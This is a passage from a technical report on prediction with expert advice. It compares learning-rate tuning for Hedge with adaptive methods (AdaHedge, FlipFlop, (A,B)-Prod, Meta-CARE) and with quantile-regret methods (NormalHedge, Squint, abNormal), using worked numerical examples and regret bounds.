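| Experts | Contenders | Standard | Compromise | N0 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.89 | 1.95 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.24 | 2.57 | 2.54 |
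| 1,000 | 50 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 3.90 | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 4.15 | 2.67 | 2.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.58 | 5.69 | 5.26 |

With two or more contenders, the compromise is at most 17% worse than the tuning that uses N0 in a pool of 1,000 experts, and at most 29% worse in a pool of a million. The pool would need more than $10^{58}$ experts for the compromise to be twice as bad. The failure of fixed rates is a real mathematical result, but it has little bearing on pools of ordinary size.

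The long-run reduction in regret also takes time to appear. With the sharper noise term g/4 and all rates doubled to match, the running example has a long-run regret of at most 1,620 over a million days with the standard rate and 1,269 with N0 known. After 10,000 days the bounds are 162 and 127, a difference of 35. But the lower rate used when N0 is known has a start-up regret of about 44 units instead of 10, which offsets nearly all of that difference. A forecaster who makes one prediction a day would wait about 27 years for the lower rate to catch up.

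The gain can matter when the pool is very large, very few experts are contenders and forecasts are frequent. For example, a statistical model with twenty yes-or-no settings has about a million versions. If only two of them could ever be the best, the standard rate gives a long-run regret more than twice as large as necessary.

### Methods that set the rate from the losses

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only learning rates of the form $g/\sqrt t$. Negrea and colleagues say in one sentence that the argument also applies to Prod, AdaHedge and Adapt-ML-Prod. Prod multiplies an expert's weight by $1 - \eta\ell$ instead of $e^{-\eta\ell}$, and Adapt-ML-Prod is the excess-loss method of Gaillard and colleagues. The claim is not obvious for AdaHedge and Adapt-ML-Prod, because they adjust their learning rates to the data.

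The known guarantees do not settle whether standard exponential weights misses this rate. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) bounds AdaHedge's regret by roughly $\sqrt{L^*\log N}$, where $L^*$ is the best expert's total loss and $N$ is the number of experts. This bound depends on the size of the whole pool, but an upper bound cannot show that a method does badly.

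On the alternating days with two contenders, AdaHedge and Adapt-ML-Prod both arrive at the standard rate of about $2\sqrt{\log N/t}$, so their regret is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{T\log N}$. AdaHedge, in the version of de Rooij and colleagues, sets its rate to log N divided by the total mixability gap so far. The gap is about η/8 a day, so after t days the total is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{t\log N}$, which gives the standard rate. Adapt-ML-Prod sets each expert's rate to about $\sqrt{\log N/S}$, where S is that expert's sum of squared excess losses. Each contender's loss differs from the learner's by about 1/2 every day, so S is about t/4 and the rate is again the standard one. Prod with this rate also has about the same regret, because its multiplier differs from Hedge's only by terms of order η².

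The best possible rate with two contenders is $\sqrt T$, so the claim is correct for all three methods with these tunings. Mourtada and Gaïffas found that adaptive methods have an advantage on some easy data, but it disappears here because the two contenders' losses differ by 1 every day.

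## Combining two learners

Decreasing Hedge has the best rate when there is one contender, and FTRL-CARE has the best rate when there are two or more. FTRL-CARE, a method from Bilodeau and colleagues, is FTRL with a penalty based on the square root of the entropy. Its weights follow the Hedge formula, but the learning rate in round t is proportional to $\sqrt{(H+c)/t}$, where H is the entropy of those same weights and c is a constant. Once the weight is spread over the N0 contenders, H is about log N0, so the rate is of the size that suits N0 contenders although the learner does not know their number. A forecaster who does not know whether there is more than one contender can run both learners at once and combine them.

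The simplest combination treats the learners as experts. In each round, learner A proposes weights $w^A(t)$ and learner B proposes $w^B(t)$. A third learner, called a meta-learner, gives a share $p_t$ to A and the rest to B, and forecasts with

$$w(t)=p_t\,w^A(t)+(1-p_t)\,w^B(t).$$

After the round, everyone can see what each set of weights would have lost. The meta-learner can therefore run Hedge on the two totals $L_A$ and $L_B$. If $L$ is its own total loss, its regret against the best expert is

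$$R(T)=\big[L-\min(L_A,L_B)\big]+\min(R_A,R_B).$$

The bracketed term is the regret added by mixing. It is the regret of a learner with only two experts, so it depends on log 2 however large the original pool is.

### When the price matters

If the meta-learner is Decreasing Hedge with the rate $2\sqrt{\log 2/t}$, combining the two learners adds at most $\sqrt{T\log 2}$ to the regret of the better one, or 83 after 10,000 rounds. A better rule could lower this bound a little, but the result of Harvey and colleagues for two experts implies that no rule can guarantee less than about $0.65\sqrt T$ at every $T$ if the two learners can behave arbitrarily.

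Combining adds $\sqrt{T\log 2}$ to the regret bound, which changes only the constant when the better learner's regret also grows like $\sqrt T$. With five contenders, for example, the best rate is $\sqrt{T\log 5}$, or 127 after 10,000 rounds, and combining adds 83. With one contender and a gap of 0.1, however, follow-the-leader has regret of at most 158 in a game of any length. The added term reaches 833 after a million rounds and keeps growing, so the mixture's guarantee is no longer bounded.

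The damage can be real and not just a weakness of the bound. Take two experts from an experiment by de Rooij and colleagues:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of expert 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Expert 2 leads from the first round onwards. Follow-the-leader copies it from round 2 onwards, so its regret stays at 1/2. Decreasing Hedge lowers its learning rate and drifts towards equal weights, and its regret grows like $0.42\sqrt T$.

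Suppose a second copy of Decreasing Hedge mixes these two learners. Follow-the-leader's advantage grows like $0.42\sqrt t$, but the meta-learner's learning rate falls like $1.67/\sqrt t$. Their product converges to log 2, so follow-the-leader's weight levels off at two thirds. The remaining third stays on the other learner and keeps adding regret, and so do small swings in the mixing weights. The mixture's total regret is about $0.23\sqrt T$, which is 23 after 10,000 rounds and 230 after a million.

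### AdaHedge

De Rooij and colleagues avoid this price by switching between learners according to a measure of the harm each has done. They take the measure from the worst-case proof for Hedge. The mix loss in round t is

$$m_t=-\frac1{\eta}\log\sum_i w_i(t)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_i(t)}.$$

With a constant rate, this is the fall in the logarithm of the total weight, divided by η. The mixability gap is the learner's actual loss minus the mix loss. It is never negative, and Hoeffding's lemma limits it to η/8. Write M for the total mix loss, G for the total mixability gap and L* for the best expert's total loss. Then

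$$R(T)=(M-L^*)+G,\qquad M-L^*\le\frac{\log N}{\eta}.$$

The worst-case proof replaces G by its largest possible value, ηT/8, and tunes the learning rate to that value. But the learner can observe G during the game, so AdaHedge sets the rate for round t to $(\log N)/G_{t-1}$. This keeps the two parts of the regret about equal, and the total regret is at most 2G.

In the three-expert example from the start of the report, G begins at zero, so the first rate is infinite. The learner starts with equal weights and loses 0.433 on the first day. At an infinite rate, the mix loss is the increase in the lowest total loss among the experts, which is 0.1. The gap is therefore 0.333, and the second day's rate is log 3/0.333 = 3.30. The second day's gap of 0.125 lowers the third day's rate to 2.40.

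The gap is small whenever the experts who hold the weight have similar losses. Let $v_t$ be the variance of the experts' losses under the learner's weights, and V its total over all rounds. For a round with gap $\delta_t$ and rate $\eta_t$, de Rooij and colleagues prove that $\delta_t/\eta_t\le v_t/2+\delta_t/3$. In that round $G^2$ rises by $2\delta_t\log N/\eta_t+\delta_t^2$, so adding up the rounds gives $G^2\le V\log N+(1+\tfrac23\log N)G$, and therefore

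$$R(T)\le2\sqrt{V\log N}+\tfrac43\log N+2.$$

If one expert attracts nearly all the weight soon enough, V stops growing and the regret stays bounded. A second version of the bound uses only the data:

$$R(T)\le2\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T}\log N}+\tfrac{16}3\log N+2.$$

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 302 if the best expert loses 5,000 and 91 if it loses only 100. AdaHedge does not need to know T or L* in advance. It also does not need to know the range of the losses, because its weights stay the same when all losses are multiplied by a positive constant or when the same amount is added to every expert's loss in a round.

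AdaHedge has a weakness that de Rooij and colleagues call a "nasty feedback loop". A few difficult early rounds raise G and lower the rate. The lower rate spreads the weights more evenly, which makes the later gaps larger and lowers the rate again. On the two-expert data above, AdaHedge's regret is about $0.42\sqrt T$, the same as Decreasing Hedge's.

### FlipFlop

Follow-the-leader uses an infinite learning rate, at which the total mix loss equals L* exactly. Its regret therefore equals its total mixability gap, so it can be compared with AdaHedge on the same scale. FlipFlop, de Rooij and colleagues' combined method, keeps two totals of this gap: $G_F$ for rounds in which it follows the leader and $G_A$ for rounds in which it uses AdaHedge.

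1. It starts by following the leader and continues until $G_F$ exceeds 1.91 times $G_A$.
2. It then uses Hedge with the rate $\log N/G_A$ until $G_A$ exceeds 1.243 times $G_F$.
3. It returns to following the leader, keeps both totals, and repeats.

In both phases the weights depend on the experts' losses over all rounds, so a switch discards nothing.

The proof must show that switching itself is cheap. Each spell of following the leader can add at most the current value of $G_A$ to the mix loss. The switching rule makes $G_A$ grow by a factor of at least 2.37 from one such spell to the next, so these additions form a geometric series and come to at most 1.73 times the final $G_A$. This gives a regret of at most $3.73\,G_A+G_F$. The rule also keeps each total within a constant factor of the other, apart from an additive constant, so either total alone bounds the regret:

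$$R(T)\le5.64\,R_{\text{FTL}}(T)+3.73,$$

$$R(T)\le5.64\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T}\log N}+\text{terms of order}\,\log N,$$

where $R_{\text{FTL}}$ is the regret that follow-the-leader would have had on the same data.

The first guarantee stays bounded whenever follow-the-leader's regret does, which mixing with Hedge could not achieve. But the factor of 5.64 can make it larger than Decreasing Hedge's bound. If follow-the-leader's regret is 158, FlipFlop's bound is 895, while Decreasing Hedge's bound for the same gap is 526. On the hardest data with 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the leading term of the second bound is 741, compared with 263 for Decreasing Hedge.

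De Rooij and colleagues tested the method on four artificial data sets, each with two experts and 1,000 rounds. After a hand-picked first round, exactly one expert loses 1 in every round, and the losses are arranged to keep the second expert's lead close to a chosen target. The comparison includes Hedge with η = 1, "safe Hedge" with the best fixed rate for the horizon (0.0745), Hazan and Kale's Variation MW, and NormalHedge, which Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu designed for quantile regret.

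| Target lead | Small regret | Large or growing regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the leader always loses next) | Safe Hedge, AdaHedge, Variation MW | Follow-the-leader (about 500), Hedge with η = 1 |
| 1.5 | Follow-the-leader (0.5), FlipFlop, NormalHedge | All the others |
| $t^{0.4}$ | Follow-the-leader, Hedge with η = 1, FlipFlop, NormalHedge | Safe Hedge, AdaHedge, Variation MW |
| $t^{0.6}$ | The same four, and AdaHedge | Safe Hedge, Variation MW |

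With a target of 0, FlipFlop's regret rises quickly while it follows the leader and slowly in between, so it ends above AdaHedge's but far below 500. A direct calculation gives about 122 for Hedge with η = 1 on these data and 9 for safe Hedge. In the last two data sets, a fairly small change in the experts' losses determines whether AdaHedge settles on the better expert. When the losses are 508 and 492, it keeps lowering its rate and never settles, but when they are 532 and 468, it does. FlipFlop's regret in these simulations was a multiple of the better method's, so the constant factor is not just an artifact of the proof.

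FlipFlop competes with only two ways of setting the rate. De Rooij and colleagues leave open whether any method can stay within a constant factor of the best fixed rate in hindsight. They settle part of this question for two experts whose losses are 0 or 1, showing that if any fixed rate has bounded regret, then so do follow-the-leader and FlipFlop.

### Protecting one learner more than the other

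Sani, Neu and Lazaric, in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, keep the mixing but make it lopsided. Their method, (A,B)-Prod, takes a safe learner A and a benchmark B, which can be any forecasting rule. The benchmark's weight $w_B$ never changes. After each round, the method multiplies A's weight by

$$1+\eta\,\big(\ell_B(t)-\ell_A(t)\big),$$

and it mixes the two learners in proportion to their weights.

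The guarantee for the benchmark takes three steps.

1. Start with weights that add up to 1. In each round the total weight grows by the factor $1+\eta(\ell_B-\ell)$, where ℓ is the loss of the mixture, because only A's share of the weight changes.
2. Since log(1 + x) is at most x, the logarithm of the final total weight is at most η times the benchmark's total loss minus the mixture's.
3. The final total weight is at least $w_B$. The mixture therefore loses at most $\log(1/w_B)/\eta$ more than the benchmark.

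Sani and colleagues set $w_B=1-\eta$ with $\eta=\tfrac12\sqrt{\log C/C}$, where $C$ is an upper bound on the benchmark's total loss. The excess over learner B is then at most $2\log 2\approx 1.39$ on any data and for any number of rounds, and the excess over learner A is at most $2\sqrt{C\log C}$.

For 10,000 rounds we can take C = 10,000. Learner A then starts with 1.5% of the weight, and its total loss must be about 275 lower than the other learner's before it holds half. The combined forecaster's total loss exceeds A's by at most 607, compared with 83 for the symmetric mixture. Without a good bound on the benchmark's loss, the forecaster can use a version with adaptive rates. Sani and colleagues build this version on the excess-loss method of Gaillard and colleagues.

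Hedge cannot give this protection. Sani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Even-Dar and others, point out that any rule that depends only on the difference between the two learners' totals can have excess loss of order $\sqrt T$ against both. The Prod update depends on more than this difference. If A wins by d in one round and loses by d in the next, the difference is unchanged, but A's weight has been multiplied by $1-\eta^2d^2$, so noise moves weight back to the benchmark.

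When A is AdaHedge and B is follow-the-leader, the regret of (A,B)-Prod is at most 1.39 more than follow-the-leader's. If follow-the-leader's regret is 158, this bound is 159, while FlipFlop's is 895. On hard data FlipFlop has the better guarantee, because its regret stays within a constant factor of AdaHedge's bound, whereas (A,B)-Prod adds a term of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

The forecaster also has to decide in advance which learner to protect. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) gives an example with the roles reversed, where the protected learner has regret of order $\sqrt T$, the other has less, and the mixture can still have regret of order $\sqrt T$. The result is also sensitive to the starting weights. When the roles are clear, the method extends to other problems. Huang, Szepesvári and colleagues (2017) use it in online linear prediction to get the small regret of follow-the-leader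 on easy data together with a worst-case guarantee.

### Meta-CARE

Bilodeau and colleagues use the plain symmetric mixture for Meta-CARE, which combines Decreasing Hedge (H) and FTRL-CARE (C). After t rounds it sets

$$w^M(t+1)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_H(t)}\,w^H(t+1)+e^{-\eta L_C(t)}\,w^C(t+1)}{e^{-\eta L_H(t)}+e^{-\eta L_C(t)}},\qquad\eta=\frac{c_M}{\sqrt t}.$$

We work through two days of the three-expert example, with $g=\sqrt{\log 3}$ for Decreasing Hedge and all other constants equal to 1. On the first day, each learner weights the experts equally and loses 0.433, so Meta-CARE gives each learner half the weight on the second day.

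| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, Decreasing Hedge | 0.417 | 0.334 | 0.248 | 0.459 |
| Day 2, FTRL-CARE | 0.555 | 0.306 | 0.139 | 0.550 |
| Day 2, Meta-CARE | 0.486 | 0.320 | 0.194 | 0.504 |
| Day 3, Decreasing Hedge | 0.320 | 0.361 | 0.320 | |
| Day 3, FTRL-CARE | 0.294 | 0.411 | 0.294 | |
| Day 3, Meta-CARE | 0.307 | 0.385 | 0.307 | |

FTRL-CARE has a higher learning rate than Decreasing Hedge here (1.98 against 0.74 on the second day), so it shifted more weight to expert A just before A's bad day. Its total loss is now 0.091 higher, so with η = 0.707, Meta-CARE gives Decreasing Hedge 51.6% of the weight on the third day.

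Nature may react to the learner's forecasts, which are Meta-CARE's rather than either component's, so the proof needs more than a bound for FTRL-CARE playing alone. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore bound the loss that each component's weights would have had on data that arose while another method was forecasting.

With two or more contenders, the rest is short. The price of mixing is at most

$$\sqrt{T+1}\,\Big(\frac{\log2}{c_M}+\frac{3c_M}{4}\Big),$$

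or about $1.44\sqrt T$ for $c_M=1$. FTRL-CARE's regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log N_0}+(\log N)^{3/2}/\Delta_0$. Since log N0 is at least log 2, $\sqrt T$ is at most 1.2 times $\sqrt{T\log N_0}$, so the price changes only the constant.

With only one contender, the same argument would leave a term of order $\sqrt T$, even though the best achievable regret stays bounded as $T$ grows. The proof therefore splits the game at a round $t_0$ of order $(\log N)^2/\Delta_0^2$.

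1. Up to $t_0$, the price is of order $\sqrt{t_0}$, which is $\log N/\Delta_0$.
2. After $t_0$, both learners have nearly all their weight on the one contender. The difference between their losses in any round is at most the weight that they still give to other experts. Summed over all later rounds, this weight comes to order $1/\Delta_0$.
3. Decreasing Hedge's own regret is of order $\log N/\Delta_0$, and adding the three parts gives the same order.

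In the running example with a single contender, $(\log N)^2/\Delta_0^2$ is about 4,800 rounds, and its square root is 69. After that many rounds, the meta-learner may still not have settled on one component, but the choice no longer matters because both give almost the same forecast. In the earlier mixture with follow-the-leader, the two learners' forecasts never became close, so the regret added by combining them kept growing.

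Meta-CARE therefore meets the definition of adaptively minimax optimal, but its proven constants are large. With all tuning constants equal to 1, its bounds for the running example add up to about $5.6\sqrt T$ plus a start-up term, while Decreasing Hedge guarantees $2.63\sqrt T$ on any data. With five contenders, Meta-CARE's proven bound is smaller only when the pool has more than $10^{13}$ experts.

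### The simulations

Bilodeau and colleagues also simulated the three methods on two kinds of data. With one contender, the best expert's loss is a coin flip and every other expert loses 1 in every round. With two contenders, the data are the alternating days from the lower bound for Decreasing Hedge. The gap is 1/2 in both cases, and the pools range up to about $10^{30}$ experts. The algorithms use only total losses, so many identical experts are easy to simulate.

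With one contender, the regret of both components levels off, but FTRL-CARE's levels off later and at a higher value. With two contenders, the regret of Decreasing Hedge grows with the size of the pool, while that of FTRL-CARE hardly depends on it once the game is long enough. In short games, both grow like $\sqrt{\log N}$. The regret of Meta-CARE stays close to that of the better component throughout.

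FTRL-CARE has an advantage only in large pools. On the alternating data, a direct calculation with the tuning used in the simulations gives a long-run regret of about $1.84\sqrt T$ for FTRL-CARE and $0.71\sqrt{T\log N}$ for Decreasing Hedge. The two regrets are equal at around 900 experts, so we would see almost no difference with our pool of 1,000. At $10^{30}$ experts, Decreasing Hedge has about 3.2 times the regret of FTRL-CARE.

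These data are also a weak test of how much loss mixing can add. The simulations use $c_M=100$, for which the proven bound on the added loss is $75\sqrt T$, more than the total possible loss until round 5,625. The meta-learner's high rate does no harm here because, after the early rounds of the alternating data, the component with the lower learning rate is never worse than the other in any single round. The test would be harder if the better component kept changing.

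Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the factor $(\log N)^{3/2}$ in FTRL-CARE's start-up term is probably real, not an artifact of the proof. They conjecture that Meta-CARE cannot reduce it to $\log N$ but that another algorithm could. In the running example, this would reduce the start-up term from 182 to 69.

A rough calculation, which sets every loss equal to its mean, suggests that the true start-up regret may lie in between. Because FTRL-CARE lowers its learning rate as its weights concentrate, the non-contenders' share of the weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/t between about $\log N/\Delta_0^2$ and $(\log N)^2/\Delta_0^2$ rounds. This gives a start-up regret of order $\log N\cdot\log\log N/\Delta_0$. Near N = 1,000 that expression grows about as fast as $(\log N)^{1.5}$, so the two would be hard to distinguish on a plot.

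### What combining adds to a single regulariser

Negrea and colleagues' FTRL method for contenders, called FTRL-CARL, attains the best rate with a single regulariser. It needs no second learner and avoids the extra regret from mixing, so Meta-CARE is no longer needed to reach that rate.

Combining still helps with easy data that contenders and gaps do not describe. In the two-expert example with the constant lead, both experts are contenders, so the guarantee for a single regulariser grows like $\sqrt T$. Follow-the-leader's regret is 0.5, so FlipFlop's regret is at most 6.6 and (A,B)-Prod's is at most 1.9.

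Lopsided mixing also helps a forecaster who is wary of replacing an existing method. A weather service could make its current weighting rule the benchmark and add any learning method as A. Over any period, the combination would lose at most 1.39 units more than the current rule, and it could lose much less if the new method turned out better.

The same device works when the learner must compete with a sequence of experts that changes at a few unknown times. Sani and colleagues use a follow-the-leader rule that looks only at recent rounds as their benchmark. They combine it with Fixed-Share, a version of Hedge designed for a changing best expert, while keeping the combined forecaster's loss close to the benchmark's. Suppose a million rounds fall into four periods with independent losses, and in each period one expert leads by 0.5. With 1,000 experts, the right window is about 310 rounds and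 the benchmark's regret is at most about 1,250. Fixed-Share's regret rate is about 5,300, ignoring constant factors. If the lead is only 0.1, the benchmark's bound rises to about 31,000, and the forecaster has to rely on Fixed-Share's guarantee, plus up to 7,400 for the mixing.

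## Comparing with a good fraction of the experts

Every guarantee so far compares the learner with the single best expert, which can be a stricter standard than necessary when the pool is very large. *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm* (Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, 2009) gives the example of tracking a moving object from noisy observations, where each expert is one possible path. Many paths lie close to the best one and have almost the same loss, so doing as well as the best 1% of them is good enough.

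They therefore define quantile regret. Rank the experts by total loss, pick a fraction ε, and compare the learner with the expert ranked εN:

$$R_\varepsilon(T)=\hat L-L_{(\varepsilon N)},$$

where $\hat L$ is the learner's total loss and $L_{(k)}$ is the k-th lowest total among the experts. With ε = 1/N this is ordinary regret. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, the learner competes with the 200th best forecaster.

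### The rate

The worst-case proof for Hedge needs one change. If εN experts have a total loss of at most $L_{(\varepsilon N)}$, the total weight cannot fall below $\varepsilon N e^{-\eta L_{(\varepsilon N)}}$. The starting weight is N, so N cancels and

$$R_\varepsilon(T)\le\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best learning rate for a given ε makes this $\sqrt{(T/2)\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is the ordinary bound with 1/ε in place of the number of experts.

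With k good experts, 1/ε is N/k, so this rate falls as k rises, whereas the contender rate grows with the number of contenders.

| Number k, out of 1,000 | log k, for k contenders | log(1,000/k), for k good experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0 |

Two pools of 1,000 experts show how the contender rate and the quantile rate differ. In the running example, the contender rate after 10,000 days is 127, but the five contenders make up only 0.5% of the pool, so the quantile rate is $\sqrt{T\log200}$, or 230. Suppose instead that the pool consists of five equally promising forecasters, each listed 200 times under different names. All 1,000 entries are contenders, so the contender rate is 263. But the best forecaster's 200 entries make up a fifth of the pool, so the regret against the best expert is the quantile regret for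 ε = 0.2, and the quantile rate is 127.

A quantile guarantee also helps when the good experts have similar but not identical losses. If 200 forecasters have total losses within 20 units of the best, the regret against the best forecaster is at most 20 more than the regret against the 200th best.

Negrea and colleagues proved in 2021 that no learner can improve on the order of $\sqrt{T\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. This was the first general lower bound for quantile regret in finite pools. For every N there are independent random losses on which, for every ε up to 1/4, any learner's expected quantile regret is at least

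$$\sqrt{\tfrac T2\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)-1.07\big)}$$

minus terms that do not grow with T. The coin-flip game shows why. No learner can expect to lose less than T/2, and a normal approximation puts the 200th best of 1,000 coin-flippers about 42 units below T/2 after 10,000 days, and the fifth best about 130 below. Hedge, with its rate set for each case separately, guarantees 90 and 163.

### One learning rate for all fractions

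A forecaster rarely knows in advance what fraction of the pool will do well. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 days, the usual learning rate is 0.074, and Hedge's regret is at most 186 against the best expert and at most 115 against the 200th best. Setting the rate for ε = 0.2 reduces it to 0.036, which lowers the bound against the 200th best expert to 90 but raises the bound against the best to 237.

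The best rate depends on ε, but in a pool of this size the usual rate gives a bound only 28% above the best guarantee for the top fifth. If half the experts in a pool of a million were good, the usual rate would give a bound 2.3 times as large as necessary.

Chaudhuri and colleagues mention the obvious remedy of running about log N copies of Hedge with different rates and letting another copy of Hedge choose among them. This adds a term of order $\sqrt{T\log\log N}$. With seven copies over 10,000 days, the mixing can add up to 99 units, far more than the 25 units gained by using the better rate against the top fifth. Running the copies also takes a lot of computation when N is very large.

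### NormalHedge

Chaudhuri and colleagues instead designed NormalHedge, a method without a learning rate. It uses each expert's regret $R_i$, which is the learner's total loss so far minus that expert's. After every round, the learner does three things:

1. It updates all the regrets and replaces the negative ones by zero. We write $[R_i]_+$ for the result.
2. It finds the scale c > 0 that solves

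$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\exp\Big(\frac{[R_i]_+^2}{2c}\Big)=e.$$

3. It gives expert i a weight proportional to $[R_i]_+\exp\big([R_i]_+^2/2c\big)$.

The left side of the equation falls as c rises, so a simple numerical search finds the solution. An expert with a higher total loss than the learner gets no weight, whereas Hedge gives every expert some weight.

Here is NormalHedge on the three-expert example from the start of the report, with equal weights on the first day.

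| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after day 1 | 0.333 | 0.033 | −0.367 |
| Weight on day 2 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Regret after day 2 | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.325 |
| Weight on day 3 | 0.163 | 0.673 | 0.163 |

The scale is 0.031 after the first day, so an expert with a small lead gets nearly all the weight. After A's bad day the scale rises to 0.091, and the learner reacts less sharply to the same lead.

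The equation for c leads directly to a quantile bound. If εN experts each have a regret of at least R, their terms alone add up to $\varepsilon N e^{R^2/2c}$, which cannot exceed the full sum, eN. Hence

$$R_\varepsilon\le\sqrt{2c\,\big(1+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)}$$

for every ε at once. The hard part of the proof is to show that c does not grow too fast. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that 2c is eventually at most about 3t, which gives a long-run bound of $\sqrt{3t(1+\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. After 10,000 days this leading term is 280 for the top fifth and 487 for the best expert. The full theorem adds a burn-in, a start-up term that depends on log N but not on the length of the game. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 days, the burn-in raises the first figure to about 1,400, far above Hedge's 115.

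In their experiment, NormalHedge compares better with other methods than these constants suggest. They built 126 distinct experts whose losses balance out over time, made k of them better by 0.025 a round, and copied the whole pool many times. Over 32,768 rounds, they compared NormalHedge with two other methods: polynomial weights, which weights experts by a power of their regret, and a version of Hedge with a variance-based rate. NormalHedge's regret did not depend on the number of copies. The other two methods set a parameter using N, and when k was 2 or more, their regret rose with the number of copies. With k = 1 they did better with more copies, because a higher rate magnified the one good expert's small lead.

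The experiment copies both good and bad experts, so the fraction of good ones stays the same. Adding only bad experts does affect NormalHedge, as the alternating days below show.

### Priors over experts

A learner who trusts some experts more than others can express this in the starting weights, called a prior π. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (Chernov and Vovk, 2014) extends quantile regret to this case by letting ε be the total prior weight of the good experts instead of their share of the pool.

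Suppose a weather service gives half of the starting weight to five trusted forecasters, at 10% each, and splits the other half evenly among the remaining 995. If one of the five turns out best, log(1/ε) falls from 6.9, its value under equal weights, to log 10, or 2.3. If one of the others is best, it rises only to log 1,990, or 7.6.

The more general form compares the learner with a mixture q of experts, whose loss is the q-weighted average of theirs. The price is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of q from the prior:

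$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The relative entropy of q with respect to the prior is zero when the two are equal and grows as q moves away from the prior. If the prior is uniform over all N experts and q is uniform over the best εN, the relative entropy is log(1/ε). The expert ranked εN loses at least as much as the average of this group, so any bound on the regret against q also bounds the quantile regret. Chernov and Vovk trace the idea to a 1997 paper by Freund and others on logarithmic loss, which contains a relative-entropy bound and so, implicitly, the first quantile bound.

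With a prior, the pool can be infinite, because the bound depends only on how the prior distributes its weight. Negrea and colleagues apply this to an infinite list of model classes of growing size. If the prior gives each model in class $m$ a weight proportional to $1/(m^2 \cdot \text{class size})$, the regret against any model in class $m$ is of order $\sqrt{T(\log(\text{class size})+\log m)}$. If the best model is in a small early class, the large classes later in the list do not increase this bound.

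### Averaging over learning rates

Chernov and Vovk also found a way to cover every ε without choosing among learning rates. Their learner in effect averages over all rates at once. In one version, it uses the rates $i/\sqrt T$ in round T, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with importance proportional to 1/i². Some rate on this list suits each ε, and it is near the front of the list unless ε is extremely small. The bound is

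$$R_\varepsilon(T)\le2\sqrt{T\log(1/\varepsilon)}+7\sqrt T$$

for every T and ε. The number of experts does not appear. For the top fifth and 10,000 rounds the bound is 954, so its value lies in infinite or enormous pools. The learner must also find a forecast that satisfies an inequality in every round. Luo and Schapire (2014), in *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting*, give a variant of NormalHedge whose bound is also free of N and which needs no numerical search.

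Koolen and van Erven's Squint (2015) combines an average over learning rates with a measure of how easy the data are. Luo (2026), in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, restates the method and its proof. Write $r_i$ for the learner's loss minus expert i's loss in one round, $R_i$ for the sum of these differences so far, and $V_i$ for the sum of their squares. With equal starting weights, Squint gives expert i a weight proportional to

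$$\int_0^{1/2}e^{\eta R_i-\eta^2V_i}\,d\eta.$$

The integral is large for an expert that has beaten the learner consistently, because R is large compared with V. It is smaller for an expert whose lead comes from a few lucky swings, because V is larger.

The proof uses a potential,

$$\Phi(R,V)=\int_0^{1/2}\frac{e^{\eta R-\eta^2V}-1}{\eta}\,d\eta,$$

whose slope in R is the weight above.

1. Whenever y is at least −1/2, $e^{y-y^2}\le1+y$. Applying this with y = ηr shows that one round raises an expert's potential by at most r times that expert's weight before rescaling.
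2. The learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, so the differences $r_i$, multiplied by the weights, add up to zero.
3. The total potential starts at zero and therefore never becomes positive. If a sizeable fraction of the experts had a very large regret, the total would be positive, so this cannot happen.

The resulting bound has the order of

$$\sqrt{V_\varepsilon\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log\log T\big)},$$

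plus a smaller term, where $V_\varepsilon$ belongs to the expert ranked εN. It is a quantile version of the excess-loss bound of Gaillard and colleagues. Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, have a related method, AdaNormalHedge, which competes with every mixture of experts at once and has almost constant regret on random losses.

Squint moves away from equal weights much more slowly than NormalHedge at first, because its learning rates never exceed 1/2. After the first day of the three-expert example, it gives A, B and C weights of 0.360, 0.337 and 0.302.

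### A regulariser for quantile regret

Negrea and colleagues showed that FTRL can also reach the quantile rate. Their method, abNormal, penalises weights through their ratio to the prior, $x_i=w_i/\pi_i$. The penalty is $\frac1{\eta_t}\sum_i\pi_if(x_i)$ with

$$f(x)=\int_1^x\sqrt{2\log(1+s)}\,ds.$$

The resulting ratios are

$$x_i=\exp\Big(\tfrac12\big[k-\eta_tL_i\big]_+^2\Big)-1,$$

where the learner chooses k so that the weights add up to 1. This has the same bell-curve shape as NormalHedge, but the learning rate follows a fixed schedule, $\eta_t=0.84/\sqrt t$, and the formula uses the experts' losses instead of their regrets. For every mixture q and every T, the regret is at most

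$$2\sqrt{(T+1)\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\big)}+\sqrt{8T}.$$

For the top fifth of 1,000 experts, this bound is 606 after 10,000 rounds. The result also holds for continuous families of experts, although finding k is then as hard as normalising a Bayesian posterior. The same analysis gives Hedge only a bound proportional to the relative entropy rather than its square root. Negrea and colleagues conjecture that this limitation comes from Hedge itself, not from the analysis.

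### Why quantiles and contenders need opposite regularisers

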